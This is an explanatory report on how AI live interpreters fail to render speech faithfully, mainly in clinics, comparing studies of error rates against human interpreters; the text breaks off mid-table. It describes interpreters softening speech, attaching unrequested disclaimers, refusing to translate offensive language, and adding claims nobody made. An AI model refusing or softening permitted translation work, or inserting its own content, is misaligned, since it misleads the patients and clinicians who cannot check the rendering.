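# Safety and faithfulness failures when language models act as live interpreters

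## What does a live AI interpreter do, and what counts as a faithful rendering?

A live AI interpreter translates a conversation between people who share no language, turn by turn, as it happens. When one person speaks, the system gives their words in the other person's language, usually aloud, and it translates the reply the same way. It uses a language model or a translation model, which is software that has learned patterns from very large collections of text and recorded speech. Tourists use these interpreters to ask for directions. Clinics, call centres, police officers, courts and asylum offices have also begun to use them, for conversations in which one changed word can lead to the wrong treatment or verdict.

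People who need an interpreter are poorly placed to check one. A doctor who speaks only Spanish cannot compare a patient's English with the Spanish that comes out of a phone, though she could look up a chatbot's answer about a drug elsewhere. She is a monolingual party, someone who understands only one of the two languages, and she relies on the rendering, which is the interpreter's version of an utterance in the other language.

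### A conversation, turn by turn

An English tourist with stomach pain might use a phone to talk to a doctor in a Spanish clinic. The phone picks up the tourist's English, and a moment later a synthetic voice speaks Spanish. Both people hear both languages, but the doctor understands only the Spanish and the tourist only the English, so neither can check the translation in either direction. The doctor's answer is the tourist's best evidence that the message got through, but the interpreter has translated that answer too.

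A screen that shows the tourist's own words in English helps a little, because the tourist can catch a misheard word. But the tourist can't check the Spanish line underneath without translating it back into English or having software estimate its quality. Headphones remove some protection, because a bilingual nurse in the room can't overhear and point out a mistake when the rendering plays only in the doctor's ear.

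Some systems wait until the speaker has finished and then interpret the whole turn. Others start while the speaker is still talking and stay a few seconds behind. This keeps the conversation moving, but the system has to choose words before the speaker finishes the sentence. If it guesses wrong, it cannot correct what it has already said aloud without the listener noticing.

### Products on sale in late 2026

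Google's current system interprets continuously. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, the model automatically detects more than 70 languages and speaks the translation while preserving the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. It runs in the Google Translate app on Android phones and iPhones, through any headphones or the phone's earpiece. The ride-hailing company Grab has been testing it for calls between drivers and travellers. Kapur (2026) reported in *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android* that more than a third of live sessions now last longer than five minutes, so people evidently use it for more than single questions.

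*Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), Google DeepMind's technical description of the model, reports trouble detecting the language when speakers have non-native accents, when two languages are similar, or when people switch quickly between languages. The synthetic voice may also change after a long pause, or stay the same while several people talk. That may be harmless with two people at a desk, but when a patient, a spouse and a nurse are all speaking, the doctor could lose track of whose words she is hearing.

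OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells its interpreter to other companies to build into their own services. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-Translate, which translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13. Each participant talks in their own language, hears the translation and can read transcripts. Deutsche Telekom has been testing it for customer support. A caller whose language is not one of the 13 output languages may be understood but can't hear the answer in their own language. OpenAI also runs automatic filters, called classifiers, that can halt a conversation if it appears to break the company's rules on harmful content.

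Apple offers a comparable feature, Live Translation, on AirPods 4, AirPods Max 2 and AirPods Pro 2 or newer, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Translate Expands Real-Time Headphone Translation to iOS* (2026). Jewiss (2026), in *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, found it usable and free of embarrassing mistakes, though neither instant nor perfect. This is one reviewer's experience on one trip, and a tourist has little way of detecting mistranslations that cause no embarrassment.

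### Cascades and direct speech translation

Engineers build these systems in two main ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the audio into text, a translation model or language model translates the text, and a speech synthesiser reads the result aloud. In direct speech translation, a single model translates the audio without a separate transcription step. Google's Live Translate uses the direct approach. Its developer page, *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, describes an audio-to-audio model that also outputs a text transcript.

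The cascade is practical because developers can train and replace each part separately, and text for training translation models is plentiful. Its weakness is that errors in one part carry into the next. If the patient says "fifteen milligrams" and the recogniser writes "fifty", the transcript still reads as a normal sentence. The translation step works from that transcript alone, so it cannot check the number against the audio, and the synthetic voice then says "fifty milligrams" in clear, confident-sounding Spanish. The recogniser may also replace an unfamiliar surname or drug name with a common word that sounds like it.

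Transcription also removes tone of voice. "You stopped the tablets" can be a question, a reproach or an expression of relief, but the written words are the same. A direct model, which translates from the audio, at least receives the sound. However, it needs much more specialised training material, because recordings paired with translations are scarcer than text.

*The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest comparison of cascade and direct systems. The researchers built a test suite called Hearing to Translate and ran 22 systems through it, 12 of them cascades. The rest were direct systems, either language models with an audio input attached (SpeechLLMs) or specialised speech models with no large language model inside. Most of the scoring was automatic, but native speakers also graded translations from one strong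 system of each of the three kinds, with 60 items for each of eight language pairs. On this human grading, the cascade averaged 81.66 out of 100, the SpeechLLM 80.41 and the specialised speech model 78.33.

Scores varied far more by language pair than by system design. The same cascade scored 94.79 from Spanish into English and 63.47 from English into Dutch. It came first in five of the eight pairs, but the specialised speech model clearly beat it from English into Spanish, with 89.60 against 80.28. From English into Chinese, the speech model scored only 54.87 against the cascade's 76.00. Without that pair, the three averages are within a point of each other.

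The three systems also made similar kinds of mistakes. Plain mistranslation made up 41% to 46% of each system's errors, and wrong terms were the next most common. The SpeechLLM left things out more often, with 10 omissions against 6 for the cascade and 5 for the specialised model. This difference could matter because an omission leaves no odd phrase for a listener to query, but with counts this small it could easily be chance.

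The designs performed differently under difficult conditions. When the researchers mixed other people's voices into the recordings, a kind of noise also common in hospital emergency departments, quality scores fell by at least 38% for every system, and most SpeechLLMs held up as well as the cascades or better. Papi and colleagues examined the outputs by hand to find out why. In noise, the recognisers often produced text that nobody had spoken, and the downstream language models, which had no access to the audio, repeated these errors or made them worse.

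Cascades were unexpectedly steadier on emotional speech than nearly all the direct systems, even though their translation step never receives the sound. But all the systems in the test produced written translations, so the scores measure wording. They don't show whether a listener would hear fear or sarcasm in a synthetic voice, which is what Google promises to preserve. All the systems had trouble with names. Gemini-2.5-flash, a commercial model included for comparison, exactly reproduced 65.8% of the names in European Parliament speeches, with variant spellings counted as misses.

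In a clinic in late 2026, errors should still pass from one stage to the next in any cascade, because that follows from how cascades are built, but the ranking of the two designs is much less likely to hold. The human grading covered short recorded sentences, not conversations in which two people react to each other. The main systems were freely downloadable models of under 32 billion parameters, small by current standards and older than the products above. The cascades' overall lead may also have come partly from the language models inside them, since the direct version usually scored higher on ordinary speech when the researchers gave both designs the same language model.

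### What a professional interpreter owes both sides

Scores of this kind measure translation quality one utterance or one talk at a time. Human interpreters work to a wider standard, which in medicine their professional bodies have written down. The main US text is the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care. Its first rule is that the interpreter renders everything "accurately and completely, without adding, omitting, or substituting", including remarks that seem redundant, irrelevant or rude. The second is that the interpreter preserves the speaker's register, style and tone. For example, the interpreter does not replace a doctor's technical term with a simpler explanation, but may ask the doctor to rephrase.

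The code also requires interpreters to correct their own errors as soon as they can and to keep their own judgments out of their words, voice and body language. When they need something explained, they must tell everyone present that the question is their own, so that neither side attributes it to the other. A draft revision of the code keeps these duties and spells some of them out. NCIHC's draft *Accuracy and Completeness* tells interpreters to ask for a repetition when they did not hear a word clearly, and to watch for any effect of their own emotions and biases on the rendering. The draft's commentary, NCIHC's *Supplements*, adds that interpreters do not omit or distort a message because its language offends them.

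Courts set stricter rules for interpreters than medical settings do. The South Dakota Unified Judicial System's *Interpreter Code of Ethics* forbids interpreters from altering, omitting, adding or explaining anything. A medical interpreter, however, may point out a cultural misunderstanding, for instance when a doctor prescribes tablets to a patient who is fasting.

*Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, examines how far machines fall short of human interpreters. It notes that some speech translation systems already match or beat human interpreters on standard accuracy scores, yet people who use the systems often find the experience worse. Borrowing from interpreting studies, the paper names three properties of the human job: immediacy (working in real time), embodiment (using gesture, gaze and the surroundings) and agency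 (being free to act as the situation requires). Of all the qualities it examines, the paper finds that current systems reach the human standard only on immediacy.

Of the gaps between human and AI interpreters, agency matters most for safety. A human interpreter who is unsure of a minor detail can use a more general word. If the detail is important, they ask the speaker, or admit that they missed it if asking is impossible. When poor sound makes this happen too often, they warn the listeners or decline to continue until someone fixes the problem. The systems Sperber and colleagues describe can take very few actions, mostly choosing the language and when to start and stop. When a word is unclear, such a system still produces some word, in the same even voice as the rest. Sperber and colleagues think existing methods could fix much of this, and that deciding when to step in is the harder problem.

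The two traditions disagree about whether an interpreter may silently correct a speaker. Sperber and colleagues at Apple define faithfulness by what the speaker meant, so a good conference interpreter may correct an obvious slip, such as "million" for "billion", and may even tone down a rude remark that the speaker immediately regrets. The 2005 medical standard does not allow silent corrections. The stricter rule looks safer for machines, since someone who speaks only one of the languages cannot tell a helpful correction from a mistake. Sperber and colleagues themselves doubt whether users would want a machine to correct people unannounced. Their paper also draws mostly on conferences, where an audience listens to prepared speeches, so its definition may not suit a frightened patient. Both traditions agree that an interpreter should render deliberate insults, bad arguments and lies unchanged.

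A rendering is faithful when it conveys the content, force and tone of what the speaker said without additions, omissions or changes, though it need not be word for word.

### Six ways a rendering can fail

The tourist from earlier now tells the doctor, "The pain is bloody awful, it comes and goes, and I stopped the blood thinner on Monday." The doctor hears the Spanish equivalent of, "The pain is uncomfortable, and I take the blood thinner on Mondays." This invented example can illustrate every kind of failure that matters in live interpreting.

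| Failure | What happens | In the tourist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Part of what the speaker said is missing | "It comes and goes" has disappeared |
| Substitution | A different meaning takes the place of the original | "I stopped" became "I take", and one Monday became every Monday |
| Softening | Explicit, angry, sexual or violent speech comes out milder | "Bloody awful" became "uncomfortable" |
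| Addition | The rendering contains something nobody said | Absent here; "and I feel dizzy" would be one |
| Disclaimer | The model attaches a warning or comment of its own | Absent here; "Never stop medication without medical advice" would be one |
| Refusal | The model declines to translate because of the content | Absent here; "I can't translate offensive language" would be one |

These categories overlap, since softening is a kind of substitution and a disclaimer a kind of addition, but separate names are useful because their causes can differ. A substitution may begin with a misheard syllable or an ambiguous phrase. Softening, disclaimers and refusals can also come from guardrails, the training and filters that developers use to stop a model from producing harmful content, and then better microphones and better grammar will not fix them.

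The swear word "bloody" shows why literal translation can be unsafe. If a system used the Spanish word for "covered in blood", it would keep the dictionary meaning but suggest that a patient on blood thinners was haemorrhaging. A faithful rendering uses whatever an annoyed Spaniard in pain would say.

Very small errors can change the meaning of a sentence. In Spanish, "on Monday" (*el lunes*) and "on Mondays" (*los lunes*) differ only in the article. Omissions can be just as small, and they can arise outside the translation itself. In a post on Google's forum, *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*, a developer reported that the spoken translation kept losing its final words, although the on-screen transcript was often complete. This is only one report, about a preview version. But if a patient's sentence ended with the day they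 stopped taking a drug, a doctor who was only listening might miss it, even if the transcript included it.

The errors also differ in how much harm they could cause. Researchers call an error clinically significant when the change of meaning could affect diagnosis, treatment or the patient's safety. The blood thinner error qualifies because stopping the drug can let a clot form, and the doctor now believes that the patient still takes it. Omitting "comes and goes" may also qualify, since pain in waves points to different causes than constant pain does. "Uncomfortable" could make the patient wait longer for care. The blood thinner error is the most dangerous of the three, but an attentive doctor might notice it, because people normally take blood thinners every day and "on Mondays" would sound odd. Nothing in the Spanish would prompt her to ask whether the pain comes in waves, unless she asks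 every patient that.

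## How often do AI interpreters change the medical meaning of a consultation?

Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, found that the app changed the medical meaning of one passage in three, compared with about one in twenty for trained human interpreters. AI interpreters performed much closer to human ones in other tests, but most of those tests used scripted lines or typed text. Human interpreters also make many mistakes, so a machine's error rate is hard to judge without a human rate for comparison.

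### How often human interpreters make mistakes

In the summer of 2005, researchers recorded 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public hospital clinic in Northern California. They split the transcripts into segments of continuous speech and compared what people said with the interpreter's version. *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) reported that professional interpreters got 25% of segments wrong in person and 23% by video. Untrained interpreters, who were four adult children of patients and one nurse, got 54% wrong. Almost two thirds of all errors were omissions. The untrained interpreters also often answered questions themselves instead of passing them on.

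Most of these errors were minor. Two doctors rated 7.1% of them as moderately or highly significant for the patient's care, which comes to about two per visit. In one of the worst, a doctor said the patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. That raises the daily maximum from four grams to six. In another, a patient said his chest did not hurt, and the interpreter told the doctor that he had chest pain.

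Patients did not seem to notice the difference that training made. They gave professional and non-professional in-person interpreters the same average rating, 3.4 out of 5, and clinicians' ratings did not differ clearly either. This is weak evidence because there were only five visits in each group, but it is what one would expect from people who cannot check the interpreter's accuracy.

In a larger set of recordings from two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts, researchers counted 1,884 interpreting errors in 57 visits. The review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* reports that 12% of the professional interpreters' errors could have had clinical consequences. The figure was 22% for untrained interpreters and 20% when there was no interpreter. Among the professionals, it was 2% for those with at least 100 hours of training and 12% for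 those with less. A machine can therefore look good or bad depending on how well trained the professionals in the comparison are.

These percentages are shares of the errors, not of everything said. In the California visits, 30% of segments contained an error and 7.1% of the errors were serious, so roughly 2% of segments contained a serious error. That 2% is the better figure to compare with the AI studies, though only loosely, because a segment could be anything from a phrase to several paragraphs.

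### Google Translate and trained interpreters in six languages

Feinberg and colleagues at Georgia State University took 14 passages, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of real outpatient visits. In each one, a doctor spoke English to a patient about matters such as blood pressure tablets, low blood sugar or a possible cyst behind the knee. The speech included "ums", repetitions and half-finished sentences. In early 2026, one of the researchers read the passages aloud to Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Human interpreters interpreted the same passages from the original recordings.

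Professional translators who had not seen the English originals then translated every rendering back into English. Researchers compared the results with the doctor's words and marked each passage correct, partially wrong or totally wrong. Finally, a clinician with 25 years of experience judged whether each mistake mattered medically, without knowing which language was used or whether a person or the app had interpreted the passage.

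The app made a clinically significant error in 28 of its 84 renderings (33.3%), and the interpreters made one in 4 of theirs (4.8%). The app's rate of such errors was higher in the four less common languages (42.9%) than in Spanish and Vietnamese (14.3%).

| Language | Google Translate: clinically wrong, out of 14 | Human interpreter: clinically wrong, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
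| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |

Some of the errors reversed an instruction. One doctor's "every morning even if you don't have a headache" was translated as "if you don't have a headache every morning". In an explanation of autoimmune disease, the body attacking itself became "self-prevention". The clinician did not count translating "cyst" as "swelling" as a significant error, because a cyst looks and feels like a swelling. Another doctor might have disagreed, since a cyst is only one of many possible causes of swelling. Because a single clinician made all these decisions, the study cannot show how much the 33.3% depends on that person's threshold.

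The paper also gives two different sets of test statistics. For clinical errors, the abstract reports a χ² of 45.07 and the results section 24.00; for errors of language, the figures are 19.78 and 7.12. A higher χ² means that chance is a less likely explanation. The test that Feinberg and colleagues used, McNemar's, ignores passages that the app and the interpreter both got right or both got wrong. It uses only the rest:

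χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of passages that only the app got wrong, and c the number that only the interpreter got wrong. From the published counts, b − c = 28 − 4 = 24. The highest possible χ² is therefore 24, when c is zero, so the results section must be right and the abstract's 45.07 is impossible for this test. The app must also have failed on all four of the passages that an interpreter got clinically wrong. The gap is too large to be chance, but the same 14 passages appear in all six languages, so one convoluted passage could have produced six of the app's errors. The 84 renderings are therefore weaker evidence than 84 separate passages would be.

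Other features of the study make the exact percentages uncertain. Two researchers mostly agreed in a trial on 20 passages, but then one coded all the app's renderings and the other coded all the interpreters'. If one was stricter, that explains part of the gap between the app and the interpreters. For Burmese and Swahili, the results list more clinical errors than language errors, which should be impossible if the clinician reviewed only passages with language errors. The language column may leave out partially wrong passages, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The translators who put the renderings back into English may also have introduced mistakes.

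The set-up probably helped the app, because a researcher reading into a phone is easier to understand than a doctor talking across a consulting room. The interpreters were also at a disadvantage. They worked from recordings, so they could not ask the doctor to repeat or explain anything. They had taken four-week courses, and none held national certification. The Amharic interpreter made language errors in nine passages, compared with the app's six, and made only one fewer clinical error than the app. There appears to have been one interpreter per language, so we can't tell how much of that result is due to Amharic and how much to the individual interpreter.

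Feinberg and colleagues describe the app as mainly a neural machine translation system that works sentence by sentence. Google's newer Live Translate model works directly from audio, so the one-in-three figure may not hold for it.

### Why LingualAI came out better

Researchers at UTHealth Houston, a university health centre in Texas, got a more favourable result with LingualAI, an app they had built. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two certified medical interpreters on three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic. The scripts had a total of 33 lines, with the clinician's in English and the patient's in Spanish. LingualAI is a cascade with an extra step that uses the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary to tidy the transcript before translating it. Nine bilingual clinicians listened to the recordings without knowing which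 came from the app, and rated them from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities.

The researchers tested whether the app was at most slightly worse than a person, and decided beforehand to accept a gap of no more than 0.30 points. The app passed on a quality only if the whole margin of error around the gap stayed below that limit. It passed on medical terms (a gap of 0.07), meaning (0.13) and completeness (0.14), but failed on clarity (0.50) and fluency (1.13). Clinicians' confidence in using its renderings with patients was also 0.61 points lower. When the researchers tried a stricter limit of 0.20 on two of the three scripts, the app passed only on medical terms.

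The raters often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and only four of the nine rated the last script. The synthetic voice may also have let them recognize the app, which would have lowered its marks. The app took an average of 9.7 seconds to deliver each message. Singh and colleagues consider this short enough for smooth conversation, but it is a long silence for a patient waiting to hear whether a lump is serious. The app is attractive because it costs much less than a human interpreter. They estimate that a ten-minute conversation costs three or four cents with the app, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video.

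The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. LingualAI worked only between English and Spanish, and most of Google Translate's errors were in languages that the Houston researchers did not test. In Spanish, Google Translate made a clinically significant error in two of 14 passages and the interpreter made none, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Passage length also affects the error rate, because one serious mistake makes a whole passage count as wrong. A 78-word passage has perhaps six sentences, so if mistakes occur independently, an error rate of 14.3% per passage means about 2.5% per sentence. At that rate, a script of 33 short lines would contain about one serious mistake.

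An average rating could easily hide that mistake. If the clinicians gave one line a 1 instead of a 5, the app's average over 33 lines would drop by 0.12 points, well under the limit of 0.30. Singh and colleagues do not report any such mistake, and most of the faults they found were in delivery (flat intonation, odd pauses, a mechanical rhythm). But a good average for meaning does not show that every line was safe, and the worst line of a consultation can matter more to a patient than the average one.

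The scripts used to test LingualAI also had none of the run-on sentences and changes of mind found in the speech that Google Translate was given. LingualAI's developers ran the test themselves. They set the limit in advance and published the unfavourable results along with the good ones, which makes the study more credible, but an outside test on unscripted speech would be stronger evidence.

### ChatGPT on typed conversations

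Large language models seem to translate untidy speech better than older software does, at least once it has been transcribed. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three tools on 20 real heart and lung consultations recorded at a hospital in Taiwan. Google Translate and GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, received transcripts that kept the speakers' broken sentences. A research assistant read the transcripts aloud to UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app that relies mainly on Google's translation technology. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of the Japanese from 0 to 5. ChatGPT's median score was 5, and the other two each had a median of 2.

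The gap looks wider than it would in a whole conversation. The interpreters rated only 40 of the 2,450 utterances in the consultations. An investigator picked these after excluding every utterance that all three systems had translated identically, which removed the easy ones. The study also included no human interpreter for comparison, and ChatGPT did not have to recognise speech.

One of Chao and colleagues' examples shows a strength of the language model and a risk that the scores miss. A relative said in Chinese that a patient's "kidney index" was very bad and that he really could not have any more injections. Google Translate mistook part of the phrase for "index finger" and produced nonsense about the condition of his finger and his kidney's index finger. ChatGPT correctly wrote about kidney function, but its Japanese translation added a claim that somebody had told the family injections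 were out of the question. A doctor might then look for advice that no colleague had given.

In another example, a patient described his head with a Chinese word for a feeling of fullness or pressure. Google Translate translated this as swollen. ChatGPT translated it as foggy, which the study's expert commentary calls clinically accurate, though fullness and fogginess are different symptoms. The interpreters praised ChatGPT for clarifying implied meanings and repairing fragments, but some of those repairs would count as additions under the medical interpreters' code. Fluent guesses are harder to catch than obvious nonsense such as "a kidney with an index finger."

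ChatGPT did well in typed English–Spanish visits too. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Language Barrier Application*, Hampers, Thieme and Hampers simulated ten visits to a children's urgent care clinic. One copy of ChatGPT 4.0 played the patient in Spanish, a human clinician typed questions in English, and a second copy of ChatGPT translated between them. A certified medical interpreter later found 23 errors in 3,597 words: 11 substitutions, 9 omissions, 2 additions and 1 comment of the model's own. Three could have had clinical consequences, but the clinician resolved them during the visit.

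Hampers and colleagues express this as 99.4% accuracy, which makes the result look better than it should because it divides errors by words, and every consultation contains hundreds of words that are hard to get wrong. There were 2.3 errors per visit, still far fewer than the 27 per visit in the California recordings. However, the patient was a copy of the same model as the interpreter. It typed its words, and it did not mumble, use regional words or talk over the clinician. Even so, the interpreter repeatedly mixed up masculine and feminine forms, and the polite and familiar Spanish words for "you". None of these mistakes changed the medical meaning, although an elderly patient might well notice a stranger using the familiar form.

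### What happens when speakers can try again

Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, tested Google Translate's conversation mode at a children's hospital in Toronto. A professional interpreter played the parent of a child with a fever and a cough, and a bilingual clinician played an English-speaking doctor. Each watched the app's transcript of their own speech and could repeat a sentence up to twice if the app had misheard it, much as people can repeat themselves in a real conversation. They went through 109 paragraphs in each of five languages.

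Retries helped more when the app had misheard the speaker than when it had mistranslated. In Spanish, where the app often misheard, retries raised the share of correct paragraphs from 76.1% to 93.6%. In Mandarin the share rose only from 84.4% to 87.2%, because most of the mistakes were in the translation, and speakers couldn't see them in the transcript of their own words. Urdu had the lowest share after retries, at 83.5%. Medical vocabulary was especially hard in Urdu, where the app misinterpreted half of the 20 paragraphs that contained medical terms.

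A few of the mistakes were so odd that a doctor would surely have asked again. A parent's "two or three" extra nappies in Urdu became anything up to 2,000, and a French child with a heavy cold was described as "really pissed off". Believable mistakes are more dangerous. The app was liable to confuse four and ten when a speaker used a Taiwanese dialect, and a child could have been ill for either number of days. In Urdu and Mandarin, it also translated a child's "drinking" as drinking alcohol.

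Brandenberger and colleagues found that the app translated better out of English than into it. The Georgia State figures cover only doctors speaking English, so they don't measure the other direction. If current systems have the same weakness, a doctor would get a less accurate account of the symptoms than the patient gets of the treatment. The Toronto tests took place in early 2023, so the percentages are out of date. The participants also knew both languages and were looking for mistakes, so they were probably more careful than users in a busy clinic would be.

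At Geneva's university hospitals, 14 doctors, nurses and other professionals used Microsoft Translator's voice mode in 52 consultations with real patients, in 13 languages. The staff said they had achieved what they wanted in 82.7% of these consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 53.8%. Feinberg and colleagues, who published the study in 2024, took this gap as a sign that clinicians may overestimate how well such conversations go.

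A simpler explanation is that a nurse can change a dressing or book an appointment without understanding everything the patient says. Staff reported reaching their goal in 43 consultations but good understanding in both directions in only 34. So in at least nine, they reached their goal even though they thought one side had not understood enough. That may be fine for booking an appointment, but it may be dangerous when taking a medical history, because a lost detail may be one the clinician did not know to ask about.

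The Geneva researchers did not check the translations for accuracy, so the 82.7% figure does not show how often the medical meaning changed. They had also asked staff to avoid emotional conversations and discussions of consent. In the consultations they watched, people often spotted a bad translation from a frown or a laugh and rephrased what they had said. It was harder to notice a recurring error in which the app turned a question marked only by tone of voice, such as "You don't have hypertension?", into a statement.

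### What patients say they prefer

Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) describes interviews with 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients who had watched simulated post-operative check-ups, some with an AI interpreter and some with a human interpreter on video. The patients liked AI for routine or urgent matters because it was fast, convenient and private. For emotional, complicated or high-stakes conversations, they preferred a human, whom they found more empathetic and better at cultural nuance.

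Privacy came up in Geneva too, where a man with prostate trouble said he would find it easier to describe his symptoms through an app. A human interpreter is another person in the room, sometimes from the same small community as the patient. This privacy is an advantage of AI that accuracy scores don't measure. However, the Boston patients were judging scenes they had watched, not interpreting they had relied on themselves.

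### When a mistake reaches the medical record

Clinics are rapidly adopting ambient AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the medical note. If an interpreter makes a mistake, the scribe may copy it into the record, where the next doctor will read it. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, 2026) tested this in five scripted visits, with three medical students playing a Spanish-speaking patient, an English-speaking clinician and an interpreter. The interpreter made 20 planned mistakes. One commercial scribe copied 11 of them into its notes, and another copied 12.

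The interpreter's mistakes were much more likely to end up in the scribes' notes when they were in the patient's words. One scribe copied eight out of ten of these mistakes, compared with three out of ten in the clinician's words. The other copied all ten, compared with two out of ten. This may be because the scribes gave more weight to the English, which included the clinician's original words but only the interpreter's version of the patient's. But one scribe sometimes recovered details from the Spanish, and its note included a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out.

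Checking the note can also miss an interpreting error. In one scene, the clinician allowed two Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four, as in the California recording. Both notes correctly listed six hours. Rabotin counts this as an error that did not spread, which is true of the record, but the patient would go home with the wrong dosing instructions.

In another scene, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had neither. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, and the patient was never asked about them. Rabotin counted such false denials as copied errors. Without them, the totals would fall from 11 to 9 for one scribe and from 12 to 11 for the other.

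The interpreter in these scenes was human, and the tests, from August 2025, covered only 20 mistakes in one language pair. A scribe listening to a live AI interpreter would have the same difficulty whenever it relies on the interpreter's version instead of the patient's own words. If one system both interprets and writes the note, the note may repeat an interpreting mistake in slightly different words and seem to confirm it independently.

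### Newer systems and use in hospitals

Reviews agree that there is little evidence on live speech. Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond translation*, note that most studies concern written material such as discharge instructions, which staff can check and correct before a patient reads them. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, finds the research on direct speech translation both scarcer and harder to interpret. Given the consultations in Geneva and the acted ones in Toronto, *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, a review from October 2026, goes too far in saying that nobody has yet used such tools in patient care or tested them on live speech.

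Hospital projects have so far produced more evidence about logistics than about accuracy. Briva-Iglesias describes a pilot of a digital translation platform that was workable but ran short of staff, and a system-wide interpreting programme that focused on equipment, scale and links to electronic records. Both can help a hospital plan a service, but neither description includes a count of clinically significant errors.

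None of the clinical tests above reports using GPT-Realtime-Translate or Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. The systems tested range from a 2023 version of Google Translate to apps from early 2026, and GPT-4o is well behind current language models. Plain mistranslation has probably become rarer since these tests, especially in common languages, if ChatGPT's lead over Google Translate on typed speech also holds for voice. Omissions and believable wrong numbers may not have declined as quickly, because they can start with misheard speech.

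## Do people get their meaning across in customer service and everyday conversation?

A customer who phones about a missing parcel needs the agent to understand the facts and want to help. An interpreter can get the order number, date and request right and still turn a polite complaint into a rude demand. Studies that count factual errors, as most of the clinical ones do, would miss this. In tests that looked for it, AI interpreters conveyed facts better than intentions, and did worst on politeness and other social expectations. They also had trouble with facts. In one large study, English speakers rated only about half of their translated requests as usable once they learned what the listener had understood.

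### Accurate words that give the wrong impression

People ask, refuse and complain more directly in some languages than in others. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, give the example of someone who is asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock and expects to miss the deadline. An American might say "no", while a Japanese colleague may signal the same doubt with a phrase that literally means "it is possible". A literal translation of that phrase is correct, but it leads an American listener to expect the report by five.

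Three researchers had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, translate five emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor. When simply asked to translate, the model kept the supervisor's first name and only added an honorific ending. It also kept the American habit of thanking the boss in advance for agreeing. When the prompt included who was writing to whom, the model switched to family names and dropped the advance thanks. With a longer prompt that included rules of Japanese business etiquette, it used job titles and humbler wording. No prompt made the requests consistently less direct.

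The etiquette rules also led to an admission of fault that the American sender hadn't made. One email asked for two more days because a colleague's dashboard was out of date. Under the longest prompt, the Japanese version added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues treat this as good adaptation, because Japanese writers often criticize themselves to soften a request. Under the medical interpreters' code, it would be an addition. If an interpreter did the same for an agent on a complaint call, the customer might hear the company accept blame. We can't tell from five emails how often this would happen in speech.

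Speakers also show their attitude by hesitating, and translation systems tend to remove hesitations. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (Züfle, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) tested how this changes people's impressions of a speaker. Eighteen people named the speakers' emotions in 80 clips from American phone conversations and rated how strong each emotion was from 0 to 5. Some heard the audio, some read a transcript with every "uh" and false start, and some read a cleaned-up transcript. Cleaning up the transcript made speakers seem 0.29 points sadder and 0.21 points more fearful. Replacing the audio with a transcript made them seem 0.23 points angrier.

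These shifts are small, and seven of the eight emotions, including positive ones, seemed stronger in the clean transcript than in the audio. Under a second way of sorting the answers, 30% of labels were negative for the audio, 39% for the full transcript and 34% for the clean one. The two methods give different answers about which transcript makes speakers come across worse, but in both, people mostly judged speakers less harshly when they could hear them.

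The experiment was entirely in English and used no synthetic voice. An interpreter's voice would restore some intonation, though not necessarily the speaker's own. *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (2026) describes the transfer of intonation and rhythm in speech translation as largely unexplored.

### Did the listener understand the request?

*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could understand a spoken request after a system translated it. An English speaker read aloud a passage of 40 to 60 words, such as a taxi booking or a list of symptoms for a pharmacist. One of four systems translated the recording into written Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then read the translation and answered up to ten questions about the request. A bilingual person marked the answers and scored the translation from 0 to 100.

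Finally, the English speaker rated the translation from 1 to 5 on three points: whether they were satisfied with it, whether they trusted it to convey their message, and whether they would use it in real life. They rated it first after seeing only the Portuguese text, which they could not read, and again after learning which questions the Portuguese speaker had got wrong and how the bilingual had scored the translation. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a usability score and counted 4 or more as usable.

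The study produced 1,738 ratings from 174 speakers in three groups.

| Speakers | Average before seeing the result | Average after | Rated usable after |
|---|---|---|---|
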